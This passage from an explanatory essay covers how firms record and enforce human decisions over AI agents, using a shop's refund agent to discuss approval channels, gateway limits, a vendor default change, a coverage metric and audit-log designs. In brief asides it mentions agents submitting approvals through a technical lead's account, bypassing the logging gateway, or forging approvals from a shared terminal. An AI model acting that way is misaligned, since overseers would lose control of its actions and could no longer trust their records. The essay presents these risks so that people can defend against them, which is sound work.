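| Approval | Grant 4471, from Lee Chen by phone at 14:05, for $82.00, order 55107 and the original card | None |
| Conditions the gateway checked | Card, one refund per order, daily total | Card, one refund per order, daily total |
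| Payment provider's reference | 90317 | 94822 |

A log that contained only the action and the word "allowed" would make these two refunds look alike.

Chen's approval has to reach the gateway through a channel the agent cannot write to. Otherwise, the shop would have Bashi's problem, where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account. Manji concludes that teams should keep separate records of who had authority to decide and which account acted, and keep agents' credentials away from the controls that govern the agents.

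The July version of the IETF's draft standard on agents' permissions (2026) describes a suitable channel. An authorisation server sends a notification to the person's phone, where the person approves or denies the request without exposing any password to the agent. If the person approves, the server can issue a grant. The draft notes that confirmations in the middle of a task still need design work, because the protocol it uses was built for requests at the start. This gap is awkward for a refund agent, which may learn the refund amount only after a long exchange with the customer.

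Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a stricter record, in which a named approver signs the exact action with a key that the company running the approval service does not hold. Schrock's example is a bank transfer of $2.4 million. The approval works once, expires after 15 minutes, and counts only under the version of the policy that the approver signed. The approver must see a readable description of the action. The agent can also state why it asked for approval, such as a large amount or a new recipient, and the signature then covers that reason. An investigator would know what the agent had told the approver, but not whether it was true.

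The signature proves only that someone used a particular key. Schrock leaves linking keys to real people to whoever runs the directory of approvers, and a signed receipt can't show that the approver read the description. The proposal is one company's draft. It would be excessive for an $82 refund, where a phone notification that names the amount, order and card would be enough.

### Conditions that software can check

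Where possible, the shop should store conditions in the gateway as well as in the deployment record. The gateway can then check them when the money moves, which may be some time after the approval. In the banking simulation described earlier, the software made a transfer even though another payment had used up the reserve that the approval depended on.

An agent needs limits on the combined effect of its actions as well as on each single action. An agent restricted to $50 per refund could pay $50 three times for one pair of shoes, or pay a thousand dishonest customers in an afternoon. The limit of one refund per order prevents the repeated payments, and the daily total caps the loss from dishonest customers. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agents' permissions, identify limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems. A daily total is easy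 to enforce when all the money leaves through one gateway, but much harder when an agent can also send vouchers, change prices and make promises by email.

A program can't apply some conditions as written. If Ruiz had written "stop if customers start abusing this", she would have to turn it into a number, such as a daily total reached three times in a month, or name someone to look at the refunds every Friday.

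### The vendor changes a default

On 3 May the vendor releases version 3.3, which raises the default limit on refunds without approval from $50 to $100. The shop never saved its own limit, because the default already matched what Ruiz wanted. The gateway enforces her other conditions but leaves the $50 limit to the vendor's software, so the agent starts making refunds of up to $100 without asking anyone.

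Something similar happened to Claude Code users who had deliberately kept the old permission mode without saving the setting. Those users had no record of their decision, but the shop's deployment record shows that Ruiz decided in January to require approval for refunds above $50. The new refunds therefore go against a recorded decision. Nobody at the shop has considered the new default, so the record should mark it "not considered".

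Her record also lists a changed default as a reopening event, but nobody was responsible for reading the vendor's release notes. Each reopening event needs a named person watching for it or an automatic check. The check would be simple in this case. The deployment record lists version 3.2, so the gateway could alert Ruiz as soon as it receives a request from version 3.3 and hold refunds above $50 until she responds.

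Suppose an auditor finds the problem in early June. Ruiz could adopt the new limit, restore the old one or choose something in between. Whatever she picks, she should record it in a new entry with June's date and store the limit in the gateway. If she likes the higher limit, she can also accept the losses from May, but that would be a separate, later decision, and May's refunds would still not have been approved in advance.

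### What share of the refunds did someone decide on?

To measure the problem, the auditor calculates what share of the agent's refunds in May fell under a valid decision:

> coverage = refunds that match a decision in force at the time ÷ all refunds the agent made

The total has to come from a coverage record, and the shop's payment provider keeps one. It lists every refund made through the agent's account, and neither the agent nor the shop can edit it.

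The auditor compares the gateway's log with the provider's record in both directions. According to Zhao, financial auditing standards distinguish whether the recorded events happened from whether every event was recorded. The gateway's log has 1,969 refunds, all marked "allowed", but nine have no match in the provider's record because the payments failed. The provider's record has 2,000 refunds, 40 of which are missing from the log. Perhaps the gateway's logging failed for an hour, or the agent found another route to the provider.

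| Refunds in the provider's record | Number | Value | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50, within every condition | 1,640 | $39,360 | Covered by Ruiz's January decision |
| Above $50, with a matching grant | 120 | $21,600 | Covered by staff approvals |
| Above $50, with no grant | 200 | $15,000 | Not covered |
| Up to $50, missing from the log | 40 | $1,000 | Undecidable |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **$76,960** | |

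The auditor can't tell whether the 40 missing refunds were covered, because the provider's record has no order numbers with which to check when the shoes arrived. Coverage is therefore between 88% (1,760 of 2,000) and 90%. By value it is 79% to 81%, because the uncovered refunds were larger than most. An auditor who relied on the log alone and counted every "allowed" as a decision would have reported 100%.

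These percentages depend heavily on Ruiz's January decision, which accounts for 1,640 of the 1,760 covered refunds. If she signed it without looking at the trial results, the share that rests on a real decision drops to 6%, assuming Chen and his colleagues read what they approved. The shop could check the staff with seeded tests. For the January entry, the auditor would have to ask Ruiz what she looked at and compare her answer with the files.

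A company could also raise its coverage without thinking any harder. If Ruiz had approved "refunds of any size", all 200 uncovered refunds would have counted as covered. Anyone who publishes a coverage figure should therefore publish the scope of the decisions behind it. The figure also applies only to refunds. If the agent had promised customers free shoes by email, the payment provider would have no record of it.

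### How existing designs compare

Software teams already keep *architecture decision records*, short files stored beside the code that each describe one important design choice. The programmer Michael Nygard proposed the common format in 2011, with a title, a status, the context, the decision and its consequences. When a team reverses a decision, it marks the old file as superseded and keeps it. Nygard worried that, without such records, newcomers who find a puzzling choice can only accept or change it blindly. The Ariane team could have used such a file to record why three variables had no protection, which its code did not explain.

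Keeping the reason next to the thing it explains is worth copying. But the original format has no expiry date and no separate heading for alternatives, though some later versions add one. The format also depends on someone noticing that there is a choice to make, so an engineer who never wonders about a default setting will not write a file about it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) comes closer to the proposed records. It puts human decisions and technical events in a single log, linked by identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The log holds three kinds of decision: approvals, waivers of a normal safeguard, and attestations, which are statements such as "this data is licensed". Each decision entry records an owner, a reason, a scope, any constraints and references to supporting documents. In one example,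 a bank's mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product, and investigators could use the log to look up which version was running that day, who had approved it and for which customers, without searching through old emails.

Their most useful idea for finding unexamined defaults is a rule that every deployment must first be approved. A program can apply that rule to the log and list every deployment that lacks prior approval. But the design has no event for a refusal or an adopted default, so a reader could not tell a rejected system from one that nobody had looked at. The log would also omit the refund agent's new limit unless the vendor's software reported the change.

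Ojewale and colleagues also built a small working version. It chains the entries mathematically, so a later edit to one breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole file could still rebuild the chain from the start, which is why Zhao wants an outside party to hold a checkpoint. People enter approvals by typing a command that can include all the answers, so an agent with access to the same terminal could presumably enter approvals under anyone's name. The shop would need to put the approval command somewhere the agent can't reach.

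Public documentation is moving more slowly. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers a template with eight main fields for documenting models. Only the field identifying the model is required. The governance field is recommended, and the other six are optional. A more detailed default version requires more, but leaves the description of a company's review processes optional. A few of the dataset fields let a developer specify what kind of absence applies. For example, it can enter "unknown" for when it collected the data, or state that nobody annotated the data.

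The draft covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work, because Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation practices for systems less mature. It therefore has no defined place for the refund agent's default limit, approval step or gateway. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Zhao also suggested to NIST that the template should include a question about what decides whether a model's proposed action takes effect.

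Any group can add such questions without waiting for NIST by writing a *profile*, an extension that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory. For example, buyers of customer-service agents could write one that requires a state and a reason for every safety topic. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and says the next version may be final. It then plans to submit the text to standards bodies as a proposal for a voluntary standard.

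### Which parts have evidence behind them

| Element | Evidence so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explicit decision by a deadline | More staff joined a pension plan promptly at one company, in a study without random assignment | Whether managers would decide carefully about AI |
| Telling approvers what an action would lead to | 80 volunteers approved far fewer bad requests | Whether the effect survives months of routine use |
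| A log that the agent's own software does not write | In the experiment that Zhao cites, only the outside log caught the planted errors | How it performs in ordinary companies |
| Decisions and technical events in one log | Ojewale and colleagues' working code | Whether auditors reach better conclusions with it |
| Signed, single-use approvals | Schrock's formal models of the protocol's rules | Whether approvers read what they sign |
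| Zhao's method for checking claims | Proofs under stated assumptions, and an invented example | How often auditors would reach the right verdict |
| States, alternatives, expiry dates and reopening events | Past failures that they might have exposed | Whether they would have changed anything |
| The coverage measure | Arithmetic | Whether companies would game it |

The evidence is weakest for the fields that matter most here. A field for alternatives might not have helped in the Nimrod file, because the people who filled in that file without checking the aircraft could have filled in the extra field the same way.

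Researchers could test the fields fairly cheaply. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the entries, and scoring how often auditors reach the right verdict or correctly answer that they can't tell. Researchers could test records of decisions the same way, by asking some managers to think through a real choice and others to approve it in a hurry, then giving both sets of records to investigators who don't know which is which. If the investigators were no better at telling the two sets apart with the eight fields than with only a signature, organisations should drop most of the fields.

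### Less paperwork for smaller risks

An organisation should ask for the full record only where the possible damage justifies it, because every field takes time to fill in and a candid entry can later be used against the person who wrote it. The organisation should judge that damage by what the system is able to do, as the PocketOS token showed.

| Possible damage | Record | Checks |
|---|---|---|
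| Small and reversible, such as a tool that suggests email subject lines | One line in a shared list | Someone looks through the list once a year |
| Moderate, such as the refund agent | The eight fields, plus a log that the agent can't edit | A monthly comparison with an outside record |
| Severe or irreversible, such as an agent that can delete customer data | The same, plus a grant for each dangerous action or narrowly defined batch | Seeded tests, and a reviewer with no stake in the system |

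In the severe cases, approvers can review actions in batches instead of one at a time. A person could approve the deletion of 40 listed accounts at once, and the gateway would block the deletion of any account not on the list.

Small organisations need something lighter. Amironesei and Dunietz advise fitting documentation to an organisation's size and resources, and the Center for Democracy & Technology has asked NIST for clearer advice on how to do that. For a shop run by one person, a dated note might be enough:

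> *11 January. I'm letting the refund agent pay up to $50 by itself, because the alternative is doing refunds at midnight. I checked 20 of its suggestions and they looked fine. Look at this again in July, or sooner if the vendor changes anything.*

The note covers all eight fields in about 45 words because the owner's authority is obvious. The owner can then set a daily refund limit with the payment provider, if the provider offers one, and compare the monthly statement with the agent's log. The statement already serves as a coverage record, and the comparison should take only a few minutes.
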